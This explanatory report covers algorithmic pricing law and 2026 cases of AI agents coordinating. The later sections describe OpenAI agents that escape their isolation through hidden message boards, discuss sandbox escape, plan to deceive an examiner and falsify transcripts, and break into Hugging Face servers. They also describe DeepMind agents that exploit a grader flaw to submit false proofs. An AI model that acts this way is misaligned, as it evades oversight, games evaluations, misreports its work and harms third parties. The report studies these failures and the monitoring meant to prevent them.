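Other cases against RealPage and its customers have continued. In May 2026 a judge let most of New Jersey's antitrust claims proceed because the state alleged that nearly all the landlords had largely handed their pricing decisions to RealPage (Koenig 2026, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*). In October another judge gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million between renters and dozens of landlords (Monterose 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*).

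### California and New York

The RealPage settlement binds one company, but California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price or other commercial term. According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk*, the law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm either as part of an agreement to restrain trade or while coercing another party to adopt the price or term it recommends.

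A shop can subscribe to a shared pricing service without breaking either of AB 325's rules if it freely decides whether to follow the service's advice, unless a court infers an agreement with the service's other customers. But the law covers public as well as private data and does not define "coercing", as A&O Shearman's *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) points out. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company that breaks the state's antitrust law from $1 million to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

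New York's law covers only housing but goes further there. It took effect in December 2025. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) describes its two main parts. The first forbids anyone to facilitate an agreement among landlords not to compete, including by operating or licensing software that performs a "coordinating function". The second forbids landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents, renewal terms or occupancy levels on the recommendation of such software. A landlord could violate the second without any agreement with a competitor.

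RealPage challenged the rule for landlords, and on 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily stopped the state's attorney general from enforcing it. She held that a recommended price is commercial speech, even when software produces it, so a law that restricts it must fit its purpose reasonably well. She found that this law probably did not, because it did not distinguish between public and private data. She read it as barring a landlord even from accepting advice from a consultant who had collected public rents and analysed them with software.

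The judge called the decision a "close call" (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test*, 2026) and found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win (Eslinger, *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*, 2026). The rule for software suppliers remains in force, and private plaintiffs can still sue landlords. New York asked the judge on 14 October to reconsider, and by the end of the month RealPage had urged her not to (Monterose, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, 2026).

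Other states have set different limits. Connecticut lets rent software use public data, as Mondaq's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing* explains. From 1 July 2027, New Jersey will forbid landlords to pay for the services of a "coordinator".

### The European rules

European Union law has no special rule for rent software. It relies on Article 101 of the EU treaty, which prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain how the article applies when rivals share information or write standards.

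Rivals normally break the law if they tell one another their future prices, whether or not prices rise. For most other information, the Commission considers the likely effect. It is more concerned when a market has few sellers and stable conditions, and when the data is recent, shared often and specific to each company. It is less concerned about old data and industry averages. The same rules apply when rivals pass information through a third party, such as a shared software supplier. One company's disclosure to another can break the rules even if it gets nothing back.

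Information is genuinely public only if customers can obtain it about as easily as competitors can. The 2011 edition of the guidelines gave the example of petrol companies that phone each other to share prices already displayed at their stations. A driver would have to travel round the country to collect the same information, so the calls mainly help the companies. Under this test, a free app that shows the prices to every driver is very different from a private feed that shows them only to the stations.

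An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if it meets four conditions:

1. It produces real gains, such as lower costs or a better product.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of those gains.
3. The restriction is necessary to achieve them.
4. Enough competition remains in the market.

Suppose three hotels let their agents share how many vacant rooms each has tonight, so that an airline can house stranded passengers quickly. The hotels could argue that this benefits the passengers and that the agents need the information to find them rooms. They could not make that argument for sharing the rates they plan to charge next month.

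The Commission treats standards more favourably because they make products interoperable. It normally has no objection if any interested company can help write the standard, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt the result, and everyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Rivals can therefore jointly write a protocol for agents, including the format of a price offer, but they may not use the meetings to discuss the prices they will offer.

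### Whether bans also stop efficient pricing

Pricing software can help tenants as well as landlords. A landlord who misjudges demand may ask too much and leave flats empty, and a program that detects this can recommend a lower rent. In a statement quoted by National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, RealPage defends its products as helping landlords make "informed, independent decisions" in a complicated market. A broad ban would prevent these benefits along with the collusion. It might also favour large landlords, who have enough records of their own to predict demand without using other landlords' data.

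The RealPage settlement resolves much of this objection. The software can still use a landlord's own vacancies and applications, which are the most direct evidence that a rent is too high. It can also use public asking rents, and the exception for new buildings helps owners with few records. Landlords lose access to nearby competitors' current private rents, which probably makes some forecasts less accurate. But those rents would also help them most in avoiding undercutting each other. The settlement includes no estimate of the lost accuracy.

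The objection is stronger against rules that cover public data. Tenants look at advertised rents before they choose a flat, and it would be odd to forbid landlords to look at them too. However, exempting public data leaves a large gap. German stations earned higher margins after adopting software in a market where every price was public, and Anthropic's pricing agents matched one another through a public listings board. Rules like the RealPage settlement will therefore miss much of the coordination wherever public information is enough for sellers to coordinate.

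A regulator can reduce that leakage without hiding prices from buyers. It could publish only the cheapest offers, as Austria does, or limit how often sellers change their prices, though Germany's experience so far is not encouraging. It could also penalise the resulting conduct, as the enforced rules did in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

### The same line for agents

The clearest common rule in these cases is that sellers may not receive competitors' private, current information about prices, customers and plans. Buyers can still see the offers open to them, and the authorities can inspect nearly everything. A law could apply this rule to agents fairly directly. A hotel's agent could read the rates on a rival's website, but not the rival's bookings, unpublished discounts or instructions to its own agent.

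Shared suppliers would be the hardest to police. If one company provides agents to 20 hotels, an agent that remembers its negotiations for one hotel could use them when it sets prices for another, even if the two hotels never communicate. RealPage's settlement relies on a distinction between training a model and running it, which is less clear for an agent that keeps learning while it works. The supplier would have to keep a separate memory for each hotel, and an inspector would need enough access to check that it did.

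Agents may also change which prices are public. If most guests send agents to bargain, as in the Lisbon example, the advertised rate will be a poorer guide to what people pay, and hotels will compete through private offers, much as Danish concrete producers did. A rival hotel's agent could pose as a traveller and request hundreds of offers to learn these private prices. RealPage's settlement treats terms given to "any natural person who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter" as public, but it does not specify whether terms given to software are public too. Requiring agents to identify whom they represent would help hotels recognise a competitor.

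Interaction logs need the same care, because competing hotels could use them to keep prices high. A tamper-evident log would be even more useful to them because they could trust it. Delaying access may not solve the problem, since the Danish figures were about three months old. Travellers should have a copy of their own booking record, and a regulator should be able to compare all the hotels' records. The public could receive averages across many hotels, which would reveal overcharging without identifying a hotel that had undercut the others.

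## OpenAI's isolated agents that built their own message boards

Twice in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents found ways to exchange messages when the company had not meant them to be in contact. In June, agents left thousands of posts for one another on a German website. In July, about 1,200 agents used a hidden message board inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was training or testing the agents at the time, and nobody had asked them to attack anyone.

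### The German wiki

On 24 May, OpenAI's agents began posting lists of links on DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Tbreak (2026) reports that OpenAI had not meant its agents to write anything on the public internet.

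A moderator noticed the activity on 2 June and cleaned up the site. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, or 77 an hour, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. When the agents detected that the moderator was deleting pages, they made backup copies and shared the locations with one another. The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst at the start of July.

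The agents' posts contained test answers and suggestions for escaping their restrictions, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents wrote about 18,000 posts under 3,700 names, though one agent may have used several names.

The wiki resembled a public interaction log because anyone could read it and its edit history preserved the pages that the moderator deleted. But the moderator could not stop the agents, and outside researchers found the posts only in late August, as Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website* explains. OpenAI could stop them and apparently did. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity ended abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the site. By then the agents had been posting for about four weeks.

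The wiki also had no reliable record of who ran the agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone could have chosen such a name, and it wasn't certain that the agents were OpenAI's until the company confirmed it in September. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found signs of agents on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Much of this is unconfirmed, and for most of the new sites nobody has identified the company that ran the agents.

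### Notes in a software store

The events that led to the July incident began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, according to OpenAI's technical report. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in a store of software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and then added their own.

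OpenAI had isolated each agent in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment. But the agents needed to install software, and many of them installed it from the same store.

OpenAI thinks its training encouraged the agents to look for one another. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they carried the habit into tasks where the tool was switched off. Training then rewarded some of the agents that did this. In one of the training runs behind the main model in the July attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents passing on data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

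OpenAI's explanation complicates the argument by Google DeepMind researchers that developers should offer agents official channels so that they don't create hidden ones. If OpenAI is right, agents learned to improvise channels in some tasks from having official ones in others. However, the agents had no official channel in the tasks where they improvised, so the incident does not show what they would have done with one.

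### Unsolvable tasks and an imagined examiner

In July the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string, called a flag, that proves it broke in. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be used this way. They did not intend this, but it is hard to check in advance whether a flaw can be used. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%.

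Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a task from this group was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. Both findings suggest that agents looked for help after ordinary methods had failed.

The fullest account of what they did next is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They report that the main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent reacted to finding the board with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

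According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents had a cheat that worked for every task within four hours. They could calculate the flag without breaking into anything, and submitting it would have earned full marks because OpenAI's version of the test had no AI examiner to check how they got it. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that an AI examiner would read each transcript (the record of an agent's actions) and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw.

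The agents therefore spent days trying to deceive an examiner that did not exist. Some tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, while others tried to interfere with the scoring or falsify their transcripts. At least 20% of the agents the investigators studied showed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts.

The agents thus believed that their actions were recorded and that somebody would penalise cheating. This belief probably deterred them from submitting flags they had not earned, but it also gave them a reason to tamper with the record. The tampering did far more damage than a false test score would have. This case fits well with Anderson's warning that penalties can push agents towards concealment, although the agents said they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people.

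If OpenAI had removed the unsolvable tasks, most of the agents on the board would have had less reason to look for it. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but it runs too many to ensure that every one has a proper solution.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 9 July, an agent with a large remaining budget took over the work of the agent that had started the board. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to this agent.

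The agents also developed rules. An agent could ask others not to change something it was using, or announce a plan and wait for a veto. Kang and Diponegoro had found no voting procedure in the published protocols they reviewed, but these agents improvised something close to one within days. It did not always work well, as when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied. After some cases of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them.

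Some agents thought that Hugging Face might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. Another agent repeated the technique and shared it, and hundreds more abandoned other projects to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help their "peers".

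That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. In less than 13 hours, agents had gained administrator-level control over several groups of the company's machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including every major coordinator of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them but do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

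The two main accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes an attempt to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already sure that their tasks had no solution. Their view has better support, because they traced messages to the agents that wrote them and read the reasoning behind each one. If they are right, keeping answer keys off the internet would not have removed the main motive.

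### How much of the harm came from contact

The incident is strong evidence that agents can communicate despite being isolated. OpenAI closed the first message board on 6 July by rebuilding the store and wiping its contents. Agents had a new one within about two days. OpenAI had trained the main model during the months when the first board was in use, and thinks this experience made the idea of a second board more obvious.

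The 1,200 agents that used the board were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands that took the test. However, harm does not rise in proportion to the number of agents that get through, because one agent can find a credential and post it where hundreds can use it. A barrier that stops 94% of agents may therefore prevent much less than 94% of the harm.

Contact between the agents also supports the case for restriction, because it let them do things that probably none would have managed alone. An agent normally learns nothing about the scoring, since it stops running when it submits its answer. Agents that were about to finish used the board to arrange for information to reach the others after their own runs ended. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own result. Others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take such risks. Wijk and colleagues doubt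 that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could have reached the same milestones alone.

They are less sure how much this activity helped. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and they sometimes interfered with each other. A single agent found the credentials and then obtained private data, the two crucial early steps against Hugging Face. It might have done so without help, though it appears to have been following another agent's suggestion. In May, long before the attack, an agent in a different experiment had used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face login to look for a file.

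The board clearly increased the scale of the attack. Without it, one or a few agents might have broken into Hugging Face, but hundreds could not have joined within a day. This fits Anderson's expectation that coordination helps attackers more than it helped in Anthropic's search for software flaws.

Two barriers failed in July, one between the agents and one between the agents and the internet. If just the barrier to the internet had held, the agents could still have shared cheats and attacked OpenAI's internal systems, but they could not have reached Hugging Face. If just the barrier between agents had held instead, single agents could still have caused some trouble on the internet. A company that can perfect only one barrier should probably choose the one to the internet, at least for tests that teach nothing about working in groups.

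### Reading the record

The investigation is the best available test of whether people can understand agents' coordination from a record. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's private reasoning.

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average transcript held two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and 130,000 hours to read them all. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI and took no payment.

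That comes to about $300 per transcript. At the same rate, examining 20,000 agents would cost about $6 million. Routine monitoring should be cheaper, because an investigation involves reading the same transcript many times with different questions. Still, the estimate suggests that most of the cost of recording, c in the earlier model, comes from reading transcripts rather than storing them.

The AI readers made serious mistakes. One missed a large part of the data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The AI reader did not make the deception clear. A second AI reader that was asked to check suggested that the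 first may have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

The readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. Anderson's rule that a monitor should be a different model from the agents would have excluded it. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had lied, and they doubt they would have noticed.

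At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, also showed an action or result that differed from what had happened. All of these were small, obvious tests of the technique, with no sign that an agent had hidden a major step. But the AI readers missed some known cases, and a more skilful alteration would have been harder to find.

OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the monitors use a separate record or OpenAI was referring to other runs. Neither report explains the discrepancy. A tamper-evident log of the kind described earlier would not fully solve the problem, because it protects entries after they are written, and these were false from the start.

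The agents did not alter their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the scorer would not read it. That made it the most useful part of the record, because without it an investigator could have seen the attack but would have had to guess that an imaginary examiner had prompted it. This advantage may not last. According to Nolan, OpenAI found that the reasoning of its next model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

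The quality of the findings depended heavily on access to transcripts. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. They believed that a word that kept appearing on the board was the name of a project phase. On the third visit, they received nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a broader search and learned that the word was part of an agent's name. They estimate that the final collection covers a little over 90% of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July.

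### Warnings before and after the attack

The records explained the attack well but did nothing to stop it. OpenAI had several earlier chances to act:

| Date | What staff at OpenAI found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | None reported |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | They let the test continue |
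| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the software store | They rebuilt the store, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity linked to the store | They stopped the test and discovered the link to Hugging Face the next day |

On 27 June an alert reached the staff in time, and they had the facts they needed. Neither they nor the leaders responsible for incidents saw why it was dangerous for agents to talk to one another. A better log would not have changed the decision to let the test continue, but a rule that a test must stop if its agents make unauthorised contact with one another might have.

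The alert of 19 July came six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. Signs of a different break-in, into OpenAI's own systems, prompted it. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team within about 30 hours of the first message on the main board, more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since the agents discussed cheating openly in their reasoning. However, OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident, so its success on the same data is weak evidence of how it would handle a new incident.

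### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began with restrictions. It shut down ExploitGym, removed the software store from the environment where agents run, and stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. Riskier jobs must now run on isolated virtual machines behind two independent network barriers. These jobs are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a controlled service that some of them need.

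OpenAI also expanded its AI monitoring, which had mainly covered agents that write code for the company. Its goal is now to cover every job in which a model can use tools. The monitors read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. They should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most severe alerts trigger a call at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. New rules will specify which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

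An hour is a fast response for a company, but these agents can act sooner. On 11 July, a Hugging Face server first disclosed data, and the company's live credentials were on the board just 26 minutes later. An alert triggered by the attack itself would have come too late to protect the credentials, so the monitors would have to detect the planning. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

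OpenAI still trains its agents to use its official collaboration tool, and considers communication between agents a potential risk but not a problem in itself. Its policy permits that one channel, blocks the others, and monitors the agents' work in case they find another.

A third kind of measure, safeguards in the instructions and software that agents receive, may matter as much as either of these. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software its customers' agents receive, the tendency to break into surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in early experiments. The company had left these safeguards out in July to measure what its models could do at their most capable. As a result, agents had the least guidance about staying within bounds in the tests that most needed isolation.

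### Who examines the record

OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. These limits excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, and the quality of its safeguards. OpenAI could also remove any confidential information from their report. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of agents' reasoning in a private version, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one.

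Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI's staff for answering questions and sharing more data on request. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their wording and redactions.

Krueger told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access. He wants dozens of independent people to have as much time and access as they need. The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the arrangement to a plane crash inquiry after somebody has destroyed the wreckage. The comparison exaggerates the loss of evidence, since OpenAI preserved over a thousand transcripts and added more when the investigators found gaps, but it is fairer about the time they were allowed. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected to the narrow scope and pointed to the German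 wiki as a sign that the problem was wider than the company had acknowledged.

OpenAI had not told the public about the wiki. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. A spokesperson said the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and so did not belong in a report on it. But in both cases, agents found somewhere to write, shared ways to cheat and tried to keep their channel open. Anyone trying to judge how often isolation fails would have needed to know about both.

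In *Import AI 472*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, draws broader conclusions from the two cases. He expects agents to create their own ways to communicate more often as they become more capable, and worries that these channels will help agents form goals of their own. Wijk and colleagues mention similar improvised boards among other companies' agents, so the problem is probably not specific to OpenAI's training.

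OpenAI has promised a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, wants legislators to extend existing transparency laws instead, because none passed in the United States so far would have covered these events. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the worst. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

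## Agents given open channels by Google DeepMind and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents built message boards after the company had tried to keep them apart. In a 2026 experiment, Google DeepMind instead gave 100 agents official channels from the start. Hugging Face also hosts projects that it designed for agents to work on together.

### One hundred agents and 71 problems

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published their case study on 3 September. They ran 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to see how a large group would collaborate. The agents had the same core instructions but different mathematical personas, and each worked in its own isolated computing environment. The researchers told the agents they were peers at a scientific conference.

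Their task was to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Some were easy exercises, and others were unproved conjectures, such as the claim that no Fermat number is divisible by the square of a prime. An automatic grader checked each submission, and each problem closed permanently after its first accepted proof.

The agents could post on a public board, send one another direct messages, and read a shared library to which the system added every accepted proof. They could also report bugs and grievances to the organisers through a private form. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt and give no credit for it.

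The agents started at 11:18 and had genuinely solved 37 problems by 12:15, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off false proofs as real. In the next 27 minutes, agents got false proofs accepted for the other 34 problems.

The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

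| Group | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and tried to stop it |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Only 38 of the 100 agents knew about the flaw, and 14 of those (37%) cheated. This is a better measure of temptation than the 14% in the headline, because the other 62 agents had no opportunity to refuse. tbreak reports that the same split appeared in independent runs.

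The cheat spread mainly through the library. Agents went there to study good technique, found the false proofs, worked out why the grader accepted them and copied the method into their own notes. Later, agents also passed it on in messages. Prover-theta saved its discovery in its memory for future runs, so an operator who repairs the library after such an incident should also check the agents' memories.

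### Why some honest agents began to cheat

The converts changed their minds partly because they could see in the library that cheating went unpunished. One of them, prover-mu, took the warning seriously at first. After seeing other agents' false proofs accepted, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff".

This was a reasonable inference. Suppose an agent believes that a check for cheating would catch nine false proofs in ten, and puts the chance that anybody is checking at 50%. If it sees one false proof accepted, it should lower that estimate to 9%, since 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) = 0.09, and after a second, to 1%. A public record strengthens a rule if agents can see in it that cheats lose their credit, but in this case they could see that cheats kept it.

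The other pressure was the race for problems. The cheats closed a problem every 48 seconds on average. If they took problems in random order at a steady pace, an honest agent that needed 20 more minutes for a proof had about a one-in-four chance of finding its problem still open. An agent called prover-nu tried to beat the cheats "with math alone", but started cheating after they repeatedly claimed problems it was working on.

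If the organisers had let several agents earn credit for the same problem, honest agents would have lost much less by being slow. This would have led to some duplicated work, but nobody would have needed to spot the cheating.

### Why the whistleblowers failed

The whistleblowers understood what was happening and used every channel they had. Prover-beta examined the library, told three other agents that the proofs were fake, and filed formal complaints. It announced in its research journal that it would stop proving things until somebody restored the integrity of the contest. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw in a private test, chose not to use it, posted a warning on the public board, reported the bug, and quit.

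Nobody at DeepMind read the complaints until the researchers found them after the run had ended. Clark explains that the agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it. Paglieri and colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", meaning that enough agents recognised the wrong but the system gave them no way to correct it.

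Even an attentive company might have been too slow. The targets OpenAI set after the July attack allow up to an hour between detecting a problem and pausing the work, and the cheats needed 27 minutes in all. Prover-rho also posted its public warning late, reporting that all the problems were already gone. The warning named the trick, so an earlier post like it might have taught the trick to agents that didn't yet know it.

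DeepMind could easily undo the damage by deleting the false proofs and reopening the problems. It lost only the computing time of agents whose problems had vanished. With the earlier model, the complete record prevented almost none of the harm during the run but allowed people to repair most of it afterwards. The same delay in repairing harm would matter far more if the agents were sending payments or running laboratory equipment.

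The 24% figure may also be too optimistic for other settings. Prover-phi suspected that somebody had planted the unsolved problems to see whether agents would cheat. The Next Web treats this guess as correct, although it reports that nobody had set out to test for cheating. If other whistleblowers had the same suspicion, some may have behaved better than they would in ordinary work.

### Ostrom's principles

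Paglieri and colleagues interpret the episode through the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Ostrom found that many communities sharing a fishery, a forest or an irrigation system had avoided overusing it for generations by making and enforcing their own rules. Economists had often assumed that preventing overuse required state control or dividing the resource into private property. She also identified eight principles that the longest-lasting communities tended to follow.

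Six of them apply readily to DeepMind's agents:

| Principle | Did the agents have it? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Yes |
| Rules that suit the circumstances | No, because the race for problems rewarded cheats |
| Users can help to change the rules | No |
| Somebody accountable monitors the users | Partly, since agents could read the library but the organisers were not watching |
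| Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences | No |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | No |

The agents shared a stock of open problems and a library. They used up the problems and polluted the library, though reading alone would never have depleted it.

The researchers want developers to add the missing parts, especially rising penalties, a procedure for disputes and a say for agents in the rules. They argue that only repairing each flaw in a grader leads to an endless chase in which the cheats are faster and more persistent. This understates the value of repairs. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed technical fixes, and a stricter grader would have prevented this cheat with little effort. But mathematics is unusually easy to check, whereas a company whose agents write market research has no comparable grader and so has a greater need for penalties and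 a way to settle disputes.

In the pricing experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, collusion fell sharply under a system of warnings, fines and suspensions, which gives some support for rising penalties. However, an outside program imposed those penalties. Agents that punish one another would need safeguards against false accusations, because a cheating agent could remove an honest rival by filing a false complaint.

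Giving agents a say in the rules is more doubtful. Villagers who govern their own fishery benefit from the rules they make, whereas AI agents are supposed to serve somebody else. A cartel also has a shared resource, the high price, which each member is tempted to exploit by selling more. Cartels last longer when they monitor their members and punish cheats, so Ostrom's principles could help agents collude as well as behave. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July gave one another notice of risky plans and a chance to veto them, which probably made the attack more orderly. A company that lets agents propose rules should leave the final decision to people.

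### Whether closed channels would have been worse

The researchers also draw on Ostrom's work to argue for official channels. Open channels give agents less reason to build hidden ones, and they let the people in charge and the agents see misconduct. The Next Web goes further, claiming that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating.

The first half of that claim is true of prover-theta, which found the flaw by itself. It is less likely to be true of the other 13 cheats, since many of them learned the method from the library. The 14 cheats claimed 34 problems in 27 minutes, an average of one problem per cheat every 11 minutes. At that pace, a single cheat would have needed about six hours to claim them all. Prover-theta may well have been faster than the average, because some of the others joined late, but without the library the organisers would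 probably still have had longer to notice.

The second half does not distinguish audits by agents from audits by the developer. Closing the channels would have stopped agents from examining one another's proofs, but DeepMind would still have had every submission and could have examined them itself. A developer can keep a full record of what agents do even if they cannot communicate with one another.

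The study, as reported, had no comparison group without channels, so it can't show whether isolated agents would have cheated less or built a hidden board. It also doesn't show how much the agents gained from talking, because nobody knows how many of the 37 genuine proofs they would have found alone. A useful experiment would give some groups all three channels, others only the library and others none, then count the genuine proofs, the false ones and any attempts to make contact.

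The main evidence that isolated agents create hidden channels comes from OpenAI's incidents, and OpenAI thinks that training its agents to work together encouraged this behaviour. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has described such training in interviews. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the models did not pick up these habits spontaneously. If the training is responsible, agents without it might accept isolation, and a developer could close their channels at less risk. Comparing isolated agents with and without this training would help settle the question.

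Paglieri and colleagues also contrast the open dissent among their agents with the hidden boards, where few agents objected. In their study, 24 of the 38 agents that knew about the cheat opposed it, while about 700 of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's hidden board joined the attack. Openness may have made dissent easier, but agents could reach the hidden board only by getting around their isolation, so those there were probably more willing than most to break rules. They also ran on different models and faced many tasks that had no solution. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the channel from the effect of the kind of agent that used it.

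### Hugging Face's agent collaborations

Hugging Face calls its shared projects agent collaborations. Each has a dashboard, as well as a server and a central file store that are mainly for the agents. An agent can start work as soon as somebody points it to an instruction file in the store. The company wants to make collaboration easy while keeping people involved, and it designed the system so that no agent can delete all the others' work, on purpose or by accident.

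A technical limit of this kind matters more as a project gets busier. Suppose agents make 1,000 code changes a day. At five minutes each, a person would need 83 hours to check one day's changes, so most rules would have to work without human review. An instruction not to touch other agents' files works only if every agent follows it every time. If the instruction applies once per change and agents follow it 99.9% of the time, they will break it about once a day on average. A server that rejects changes to other agents' files prevents all of these violations, unless an agent finds a way around the server.

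DeepMind's experiment fits this reasoning. Of the 38 agents that knew how to cheat, 14 did so despite being told not to. The system itself enforced the rule that closed each problem after one accepted proof, and no agent is reported to have got around that rule.

But a server can enforce only what it can check. If a project requires a second agent to approve every change, the server can confirm the approval, but not that the second agent read the change carefully. Two agents could meet the rule by approving each other's work unread, and the record would still show an author, a reviewer and an approval for each change, so a count of approved changes is better evidence of activity than of quality.

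Trading approvals counts as collusion under the broad definition from Hammond and colleagues, which includes two agents helping each other past a safety check. The agents do not need a secret channel and may not need an explicit agreement, since an agent that readily approves others' work may have its own work approved in return.

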